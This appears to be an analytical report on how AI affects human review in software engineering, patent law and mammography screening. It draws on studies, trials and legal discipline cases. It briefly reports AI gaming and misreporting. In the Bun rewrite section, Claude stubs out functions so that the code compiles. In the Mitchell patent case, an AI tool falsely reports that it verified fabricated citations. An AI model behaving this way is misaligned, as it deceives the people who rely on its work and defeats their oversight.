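For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 afterwards. On these percentages, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company also began to let AI approve some pull requests automatically, so people no longer made the decision in those cases.

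Writing the code had become cheap by comparison. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is about $19 per pull request, perhaps the cost of ten minutes of an engineer's time.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts do not capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

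Still, people stopped reviewing about a fifth of the pull requests and the share of reverts did not rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or people had never caught many faults of this kind. The company may also have sent its safest changes down the unreviewed route. Under either of the first two explanations, a human reviewer adds cost without reducing errors much, at least the errors that lead to reverts. (Reviewing has another use, which is to teach programmers how their colleagues' code works.)

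Some reviewers still seemed to be doing real work. AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of the same size and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merge. But they didn't go through more rounds of revision, so it is unclear how much the comments affected the code. Nobody planted known faults in the pull requests to see how many the reviewers would find.

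The decline in human review extends beyond one company, though it is milder in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that a second person reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. The rate fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", who run many agents, but only about half of these people's work was reviewed even before agents existed.

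*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads. They described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They also found AI useful for understanding a pull request and deciding which parts needed their attention. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) complained of low-effort, AI-written submissions from newcomers. As an extreme case, the software company StrongDM includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to its agents.

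### Far more code, a few more releases

Merging more pull requests does not necessarily give users more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with data on which AI tools they used. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of line completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

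| What they counted | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

The two studies roughly agree about pull requests, the last stage that He and colleagues measured. A team can open twice as many pull requests yet publish only 30 per cent more releases, because someone still has to decide what belongs in a release, make the parts work together and fix what breaks.

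Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the material it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material makes up for a shortage of human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and so does an unlimited amount.

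In the model, AI's work has no value until a person has reviewed it. The company in the other study avoided this constraint by merging about a third of its pull requests without human review. A firm that does this can merge far more code with the same reviewers, but it will also merge any faults they would have caught.

Counting releases may also understate the gain. Each release could contain more than before, and a company that runs its software as an online service can deploy merged changes without publishing a numbered release. The data leave out most software that businesses write for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large marketplaces and no increase in total usage. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

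### What developers want to keep

Developers say they want to keep the final decision. In 2025, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues asked 860 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines (*What Should I Do?*, 2026). In August and September 2026, another 258 developers (217 at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and 41 at the drug company Pfizer) each rated the guidelines for the kinds of work they did.

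| Guideline | Share who want to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Use AI to explain unfamiliar code and diagnose problems, with links to its sources | 98% |
| Use AI for routine development tasks whose results people can verify | 97% |
| Have AI make changes in small steps and hold consequential ones for human sign-off | 94% |
| Don't let AI alter live systems, security settings or access rights on its own | 86% |
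| Don't let AI make final decisions on security- or performance-critical code | 84% |
| Don't let AI make final decisions on consequential design and planning questions | 84% |
| Don't let AI certify the quality of its own work | 83% |

This is close to the sequence claim, except that developers care about whether they can check a task as well as how much harm an error would do. Support for the prohibitions is a little weaker than support for delegating. One participant who disagreed with the rule on design and planning thought AI could make logistical decisions much better than people.

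The evidence has limits. Only 8.3 per cent of the Microsoft developers invited to the later survey responded, and Pfizer was the only one of the five other companies the researchers approached that took part. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. A sensible rule is also harder to follow than to endorse when twice as many pull requests are waiting. Some participants already have a second AI model review changes before their colleagues do, but Choudhuri and colleagues say it is an open question whether that will be enough.

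### Approving a million lines

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising the work alone. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once and turned 535,496 lines of Zig into a pull request that added just over a million lines. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both have an interest in a favorable account.

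At two seconds a line, reading that pull request would take one person about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. Sumner compared a lot of the new code with the old, but he relied mainly on tests. Bun's tests are written in a separate language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, some 60,000 tests made about 1.4 million checks. He merged the code only after every test had passed on every type of computer Bun supports and he had made sure that the tests were really running.

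Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

When a problem kept coming back, Sumner changed the instructions instead of the code. When asked to make the program compile, for example, Claude had started replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the replacements stopped within a few hours.

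So he was approving the process more than the code itself. He had spent three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, knew what the tests covered, and had checked that the AI reviewers were finding real discrepancies. He also made the choices that shaped the result, such as translating everything at once and keeping the old structure. His approval was more than a formality, though he could not have vouched for any line he hadn't read.

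Sumner also treated merging and releasing as separate decisions. When he merged the new version, he was confident enough to commit to it but not to release it. Anthropic put the unreleased version into Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026), a programmer, found signs of it when he inspected his own copy.

The new version fixes 128 bugs, but the translation introduced at least 19 faults that the tests missed. The team has since fixed them all. In one, Claude set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, next to a comment that described the number as a placeholder. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. A person who read that line would have had good reason to question it, but two AI reviewers let it through. Catalini and colleagues expect this sort of shared blind spot when AI checks AI.

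A translation is also unusually easy to test, because the old program shows what the new one should do. For a new product, somebody first has to decide what counts as correct.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Testing runs a program on example inputs. In formal verification, a programmer states a property that the program should have, and someone writes a mathematical proof that the property holds for every permitted input. A computer then checks each step of the proof.

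Trying to prove that code is correct can reveal a bug that random tests would probably miss. For example, a 32-bit whole number can be anything from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart. On many systems, a function that removes the minus sign from a number returns this one unchanged. A million random tests have about a one in 4,300 chance of trying it, but an attempt to prove that the result is never negative would fail because of it.

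Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects could afford them. AI makes them much cheaper to write. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a post about the future of formal verification, that a model's hallucinations do no harm, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the agent has to try again. The checker is itself a small, verified program. The cost of verifying whatever the proof covers then no longer depends on an expert's wage or experience.

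In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied formal verification to 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that other programs reuse. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs come to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and no one has to read them to rely on the result.

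People do have to read what has been proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantees. They cover the 239 entry points where Google's OSS-Fuzz project already fed random data into the libraries. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, a type that few laptops use. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory.

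Somebody still had to choose that property. It is a good choice for security, and an easy one, since hardly anyone wants a program that crashes. But an image library that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy it too. Similarly, an absolute-value function that always returns zero never gives a negative result, so the programmer also has to specify that the result must equal either the original number or its negative.

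For payroll software or a heart monitor, the list of requirements is long and partly a matter of opinion, and the checker cannot detect a missing requirement. Deciding on those requirements is what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, and formal verification makes it a larger share of the work left to people.

In one case from mathematics, experts had vetted the formal statement of a theorem long before anyone had a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, which by his own account far outpaced him near the end, so AI did much of the creative work too. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)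 certified it as correct. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran their own checks, some using independently written checkers, and found no errors. Human judgment was needed to establish that the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which the experts' earlier vetting had done. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is preparing a readable account with the help of several AI models, but the 265-page draft of 22 November rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

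## Patent lawyers

Until a patent reaches court, lawyers can only judge the draft by reading it, whereas programmers can run tests on code that AI has written. A badly chosen word in a patent application may do no harm until a lawsuit ten years later.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. The application describes the invention and ends with numbered claims, which define what the patent covers. In general, a product infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists, so each extra feature narrows the protection.

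Suppose an inventor has built a kettle that switches off when steam reaches a sensor in its lid. If her lawyer claims a kettle with a steam sensor in the lid, a rival can copy the idea and put the sensor in the handle. If the lawyer claims every kettle that switches itself off, the claim also covers older kettles with thermostats, so the patent office should refuse it. He might settle on a sensor "positioned to detect steam", which is deliberately vague about the location. He can't be vague about everything, because the application has to teach someone in the field how to make the invention.

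How broadly a lawyer should draft a patent's claims depends on what rivals are likely to try and how much risk the client will accept. Deciding this is judgment in Agrawal and colleagues' sense. Mistakes are hard to undo because, after filing, the lawyer can reword the claims but can't add anything new to the description.

Other parts of the work are more routine. outerspaceip's *How AI Is Changing Patent Drafting* (2026), a post on a small patent blog, credits AI with checking that the description supports every term in the claims, writing standard passages about parts such as batteries, and generating dependent claims. A dependent claim adds a feature to an earlier claim, for example "the kettle of claim 1, with the sensor in the handle". The owner can still rely on it if a court strikes down the broader claim.

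IPWatchdog's *How Successful Patent Practitioners Are Putting AI to Work* (2026) recommends that lawyers bring an AI-generated list of issues and preliminary claim to the interview with the inventor. The lawyer still decides the strategy, much as we would expect if AI takes over synthesis and checking first while people keep the consequential decisions. But a lawyer who starts from the AI's preliminary claim may never think of a broader one.

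### An experiment with 133 lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested how AI affects both patent drafts and the lawyers who write them. Autor is the MIT economist who, with Manyika, argued for tools that multiply expertise. His six co-authors work for Google.

박정환's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, describes the design in detail. The researchers approached 24 US law firms that regularly handle Google's patents, and 11 took part. They randomly gave 90 of the 133 participating lawyers an AI writing tool for three months, while the other 43 worked without one. The tool, an unreleased Google product called InFlow, could rewrite a chosen sentence, insert a new one, comment on the draft and look for inconsistencies in it, so it did some of the checking as well as the writing.

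After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers wrote part of a patent application from notes and drawings for an imaginary invention. Those with the tool could use it for these drafts. In the final test, everyone had to correct a draft full of errors without AI, a task lawyers call redlining. In ordinary practice, reviewers look for what they call "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that narrow a patent unnecessarily. If the kettle application says that the sensor must be in the lid, a rival that puts the sensor in the handle can argue that it doesn't infringe the patent.

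Six attorneys from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI. Two of them scored each piece from 1 to 5 on whether it would stand up in court, its technical accuracy, its completeness, its clarity and its "strategic ambiguity", which meant keeping the claims broad and flexible within the patent office's rules.

| Test | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (without the tool / with it) | Difference for lawyers given the tool |
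|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, about day 10 | Lawyers given the tool | 35 / 70 | 0.34 SD better |
| Second draft, about day 90 | Lawyers given the tool | 31 / 67 | 0.38 SD better |
| Redlining, about day 90 | Nobody | 29 / 62 | Seniors 0.45 SD better, juniors no better on average |

An improvement of 0.34 SD would move a typical lawyer up about 10 places in a ranking of 100 lawyers working without AI. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) improved more than senior lawyers while they had the tool. The gain was slightly larger at 90 days, but the second task was harder and Google had updated the tool several times in between, so the difference doesn't show that the lawyers had become better at using AI.

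The drafting tests also left out the most important decision, which is how much to claim. The experimental plan in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) specified that participants would be given the main claim. They then wrote the dependent claims and the detailed description. The improvement in drafts is therefore good evidence that AI helps with the writing around a claim, but weaker evidence that it helps a lawyer make that decision. Redlining came closer to testing it, since the lawyers had to correct the claims.

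The two graders often disagreed, and their scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.59. Some disagreement is natural when experts have to judge whether a phrase's vagueness is useful. The disagreement also means that the scores reflect patent attorneys' opinions of a draft, which may differ from how it would fare in court.

### Why the juniors' result is uncertain

After three months with the tool, the seniors were better at finding and correcting mistakes without it, but the juniors, on average, were not. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, the authors' own account, reports more strong scores and more low ones among these juniors than among juniors who had worked without AI.

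Only 24 juniors took the final test, and seven of them were in the group without AI. From those numbers alone, the margin of error on the difference between the two junior groups is roughly ±0.9 SD. The experiment would probably have missed a gain or loss among the juniors with AI as large as the seniors' gain. Seven people are also too few to show how much juniors' scores normally vary. The same rough calculation for the seniors gives ±0.5 SD, before any statistical adjustment for differences between firms, so there is some doubt about their gain too.

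The registered plan allowed for up to 350 participants and had them redline drafts in both rounds. They redlined only in the second round, so there is no earlier score to show who was already good at it. Random assignment should even out such differences in a large group, but it can easily fail among 24 people. About a third of each group had also dropped out by the final test. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that three months can't establish what happens over a career.

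Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, reports that Google ran the experiment and covered its direct costs. The MIT committee that reviews research on people decided that the university was not taking part. Google describes the experiment as independent research that Autor did during a fellowship at the company. Google also made the tool and is a client of every firm involved. According to the registration, the group with AI was twice the size of the other partly to serve Google's "product user acquisition goals". That choice left fewer lawyers in the group without AI, where the final test is weakest. However, the outside graders didn't know who had used the tool, and the finding about juniors doesn't help Google promote it.

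Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already understood the foundations could use the tool to improve their skill. If he is right, patent firms face the "Missing Junior Loop" that Catalini and colleagues predict, because juniors who skip the years of drafting without AI may never learn to supervise it safely.

The experiment doesn't show that this is happening. The finding of no average gain comes from comparing juniors who had AI with juniors who didn't, and both groups may have learned something in three months. On average, the juniors with AI reviewed about as well as the others and wrote better drafts in the meantime, which a firm might consider a good outcome.

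If the split in the juniors' scores is real, another possible explanation is that some juniors asked the tool to criticise their drafts and thought about its comments, while others accepted whatever it wrote. The average would then combine good results from the first group with poor results from the second, and a firm could address the poor results by changing how juniors use the tool.

Alternatively, the seniors may only have got better at spotting the mistakes AI makes, which is a narrower skill than judgment. AI had generated the faulty draft in the redlining test, and the lawyers with the tool had spent three months reading AI's prose. The skill would still be useful, since more and more of the drafts they review will come from AI. But juniors had the same exposure, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation unless only experienced lawyers benefit from it.

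An experiment by Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more encouraging for beginners. Some law students used AI in the first stage of the work. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, these students did better later, contrary to the hypothesis, because AI had helped them understand the legal rules better. But when students used AI to revise their work, the stronger writers sometimes did worse. Schwarcz suggests that they were tired, short of time or too ready to defer to the software.

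In Minnesota, beginners learned from AI, but it sometimes harmed the better writers, which is nearly the reverse of the patent result. The difference in tasks may explain this. A student who uses AI to understand the rules still has to apply them, whereas a junior who has AI write a description may skip the work they would have learned from. Schwarcz remains cautious about giving AI to first-year students, who he thinks should develop core skills first.

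A law firm could easily miss the problem if it exists. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* cites a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI improved novices' performance by 34 per cent and did little for the most experienced. Results like that come from people who still have the tool, and the patent drafts show the same pattern. A partner who judges associates by their drafts will see the juniors catching up and may trust them with reviews they can't do. To find out whether they can review, the partner would have to take the tool away for an afternoon, as the University of Sydney did with its supervised exam. A firm that decides a senior with AI needs no juniors would lose its future reviewers, however well the tool teaches. Doctors face the separate danger of losing skills they already have.

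### Drafts by AI alone

The experiment had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the lawyers improved on what the software would have produced by itself. In-house lawyers have begun to say that human drafters might not improve on it. At a conference in October 2026, current and former counsel from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-drafted patents better than human-drafted ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*.

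In-house counsel's opinions are useful evidence because they pay for patents and have to deal with the consequences. But both companies develop AI, "often" is imprecise, and a draft that impresses an attorney can still fail in court. The comparison also depends on how much a person contributed to the AI drafts. If a lawyer had already chosen the main claim, as in the experiment, the software did better on the easier part of the job.

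LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports a comparison of 13 AI tools with human lawyers on 30 contract drafting tasks. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7 per cent of the time. The best lawyer reached 70 per cent and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3 per cent. If each attempted all 30 tasks, the best tool produced one more reliable draft than the best lawyer and five more than the typical lawyer.

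Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the default chat model in the patent tool for part of the experiment, and newer models have since overtaken it. More than a quarter of the contracts it drafted in the benchmark were unreliable. Whether a lawyer should review its contracts depends on how many of the unreliable ones the lawyer would catch, which the benchmark didn't measure because it compared only first drafts. A lawyer who writes worse contracts than the software might still be good at finding its mistakes, because finding an error in a clause is a different task from writing one.

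### The second AI that checked the first

In 2025 Brian Mitchell, a San Francisco patent attorney, was representing Magpul, a maker of firearms accessories, in a lawsuit over ammunition magazines. The two sides disagreed about what ten terms in the patents meant. In such a dispute, each side proposes definitions and supports them with quotations from the patent and its prosecution history, the record of the applicant's exchanges with the patent office. Lawyers call these documents the intrinsic record.

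Mitchell uploaded the record and asked an AI tool to find supporting passages. Only two of his chart's 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions were real, and none of its 26 citations to the prosecution history were. He told the judge that he had asked the tool to confirm that the quotations were verbatim and to double-check its work, and that it had reported doing both. He had then given the results to a different AI tool. According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, he said that the second tool missed the errors and "compounded the problem".

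Mitchell had divided the work as the sequence claim describes, with AI doing the synthesis and validation while he kept the decision. His decision to file the chart added no independent check, because everything he knew about the quotations came from the tools he was supposed to be supervising. As Catalini and colleagues would expect, two AI checks gave him more confidence without making the chart any more accurate.

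The check he needed was also very easy. Any document reader's search function shows whether a sentence appears in a file, and it doesn't fail in the ways a language model does. He could have looked up all 48 citations by hand in four hours, at five minutes each. The opposing lawyer checked them and put the cost of sorting out the errors at around $10,000.

Magpul brought in other lawyers, and Mitchell lost his leading role in the case. In August 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published its own order against him. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*, reports that the office publicly reprimanded him but did not suspend him. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, discusses the same order, focusing on the failure of the second AI.

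The office can also require training, as it did in an earlier case described in *AI discipline*, a post on a legal ethics site. It ordered a trademark lawyer named Matos to take courses on AI after he filed citations he couldn't support. These orders rest on lawyers' old duty to check that what they submit is accurate. Guidance that the USPTO (2024) issued two years before the Mitchell order applies that duty and lawyers' other existing obligations to work done with AI.

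Other tribunals have gone further. ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with 12000 fine for AI generated submissions* reports that a judge in a separate patent case fined lawyers $12,000 over unverified AI submissions and ordered one of them to certify how his firm would prevent a repeat. In October 2026 the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI* (2026) confirmed a six-month suspension for a lawyer who had filed a brief with AI hallucinations and made false statements to a court about his use of AI. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had already suspended him and a second attorney. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports that the two admitted they had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers, which suggests that lawyers also sign unchecked work they get from other people.

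The engineering boards' rules concern whether an engineer directed the work from the start. These lawyers got into trouble for filing something false, which they could have avoided by checking every citation, even if AI had written everything. The threat of punishment gives lawyers a good reason to look up citations, and opponents in court have a good reason to catch those who don't. The threat does much less to protect the kettle patent. If AI suggests too narrow a claim and the lawyer approves it without much thought, the application contains nothing false. The inventor may find out years later, when a rival moves the sensor to the handle, and even then she would struggle to show that a careful lawyer would have chosen differently.

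### Cheaper drafts and more of them

A Lawfare research report co-written by Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that clients may not spend less on patents even if AI cuts the cost of an application. One reason is that regulation reserves much legal work for licensed lawyers. The other is that legal work is often adversarial, so one side can match what the other gains from a better tool.

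Suppose a company files 100 patent applications a year at $10,000 each, and AI cuts the price to $6,000. If it still files 100, it saves $400,000. If it files 167, it spends about as much as before. It has a reason to file more when its competitors do, because it may have to search for, design around or challenge every patent they hold. They may all end up with more patents and no advantage over each other. The same can happen in a lawsuit. If a lawyer uses AI to write fifty more arguments in an afternoon, the other side has to answer them and a judge has to read them.

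The argument is weaker for work without an opponent, such as a simple will, and courts can limit the length of what people file. Some of the extra work is also useful, since an inventor who couldn't afford a patent at $10,000 may get useful protection for $6,000. Total spending could rise or fall, depending on how much more people file when the price drops. The patent experiment couldn't measure that because it gave every lawyer the same tasks.

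More applications would also mean more decisions about how much to claim. That should keep experienced patent lawyers in demand, as Gans and Goldfarb's theory predicts, but it doesn't guarantee them time to decide well. If a lawyer must approve 167 applications in the time she used to spend approving 100, and AI has sped up only the drafting, each claim gets 40 per cent less of her attention.

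## Breast cancer screening

When radiologists miss a breast cancer, it often comes to light within two years, because the tumour grows until the woman or her doctor notices it. Cancer registries record these cases, so researchers can count the cancers radiologists miss with and without AI. By comparison, a patent lawyer may wait ten years to learn that a claim was too narrow.

European screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually every two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree or are unsure, they or their colleagues look again. The programme then clears the woman or recalls her for more scans and perhaps a biopsy. The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that it catches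 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At 50 mammograms an hour, that is about 45 hours of reading for each extra cancer.

An interval cancer is one that screening failed to detect and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. In about 20 to 30 per cent of them, radiologists re-examining the earlier mammogram can see highly suspicious signs. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers, including interval cancers. A false alarm is the recall of a woman who turns out not to have cancer.

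### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first to randomly assign women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI.

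In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start but read the image before switching on the marks. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1 per cent for risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

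*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group. That is 44 per cent fewer with AI, the same as in the interim results. The table scales the trial's results to a programme that screens 50,000 women.

| Per 50,000 women | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
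|---|---|---|
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 103,700 | 57,700 |
| Hours, at 50 readings an hour | 2,075 | 1,155 |
| Cancers found at screening | 248 | 319 |
| Interval cancers | 88 | 77 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarms | 723 | 728 |

The programme would save about 920 hours, or 23 working weeks for one radiologist. This estimate uses Lång and colleagues' assumption of 50 readings an hour; nobody timed the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that no colleague will look again may take longer over each image.

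The 12 per cent fall in interval cancers is not statistically significant. The trial had 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, and the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that a programme can drop most second readings without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that AI reduces later diagnoses, a claim made in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which is based on The Lancet's press material.

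The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but the AI group had 65 more. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cancers. Some would probably have appeared after the two years, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

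The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overtreatment. AI-supported screening found 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, but no more of the lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be overtreated. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help show whether AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, because if it did, there should be fewer left to find.

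All the readings took place at one hospital unit, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial tested software that is now several years old. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the mammograms so they can rerun the comparison with newer versions.

### Who gets a second look

In MASAI, a radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, so AI augmented that decision, but it also automated part of the work. In the interim results, 92 per cent of the women in the AI group scored below 10, and for nearly all of them the software had removed the second reader. If it gave a woman with a tumour a score of 9 rather than 10, one radiologist read her mammogram instead of two, and nobody reviewed that choice. This resembles the program that tries four hundred beams and shows the engineer three, except that here the software determines how much expert attention each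 case gets.

AI can also lead to extra screening for some women. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports a trial among women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

The radiologists in MASAI changed which women were recalled. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the software put 490 in its top category. The radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls by about a third. Some of those 301 may have had a cancer that appeared later, which the interim results came too early to show, so we can't tell how often the radiologists were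 right to overrule the software. Experiments on radiologists test this more directly.

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's risk score to influence radiologists, and designed the trial "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to be more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms about low-risk ones. They argue that this did no harm because the rate of false alarms stayed the same. But that rate would not rise if radiologists trusted low scores too much and missed cancers. The later count of interval cancers is a better test, and it showed no sign of such harm. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once they believe it is safe.

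In the interim results, the remaining reader found few cancers among the women at lowest risk. Radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one for every 100 hours of reading. These mammograms accounted for two thirds of all the readings in the AI group and 2.5 per cent of the cancers found. If a radiologist's time costs $200 an hour (an illustrative figure), each of those six cancers cost about $20,000 to find, not counting the cost of false alarms. A health service might well think that worth paying, but one that is short of radiologists also has to consider what else they could have found in those 100 hours.

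### When no radiologist looks

A Spanish trial tested what would happen if AI alone cleared these women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) applied two methods to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, Transpara classified examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every examination went through both methods, so no woman depended on the software alone.

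| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI method found 15 per cent more cancers with 64 per cent less reading. It also recalled 15 per cent more women, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance.

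The extra cancers came from the examinations that people still read. Clearing the others without a radiologist missed 11 cancers that double reading had caught. According to OncoDaily's summary, nine of those 11 were in examinations with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. The reported workloads imply that the software missed roughly one known cancer per 5,400 ordinary mammograms it cleared, close to the rate at which the Swedish radiologists found cancers in the same risk group. With tomosynthesis, it missed about one per 1,000. A programme therefore can't assume that a cut-off that worked on one kind of image is safe for another. The trial also couldn't measure interval cancers separately for each method, because every woman had both.

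Telling a woman with cancer that her mammogram is normal is the most serious mistake in screening. The case for letting AI decide that low-risk mammograms are normal is that this mistake would be rare among them, even though each one could do great harm. The sequence claim implies that a person would keep this decision, but under the review rule, reading low-risk mammograms is one of the first tasks to take away from radiologists, because they would prevent so few errors.

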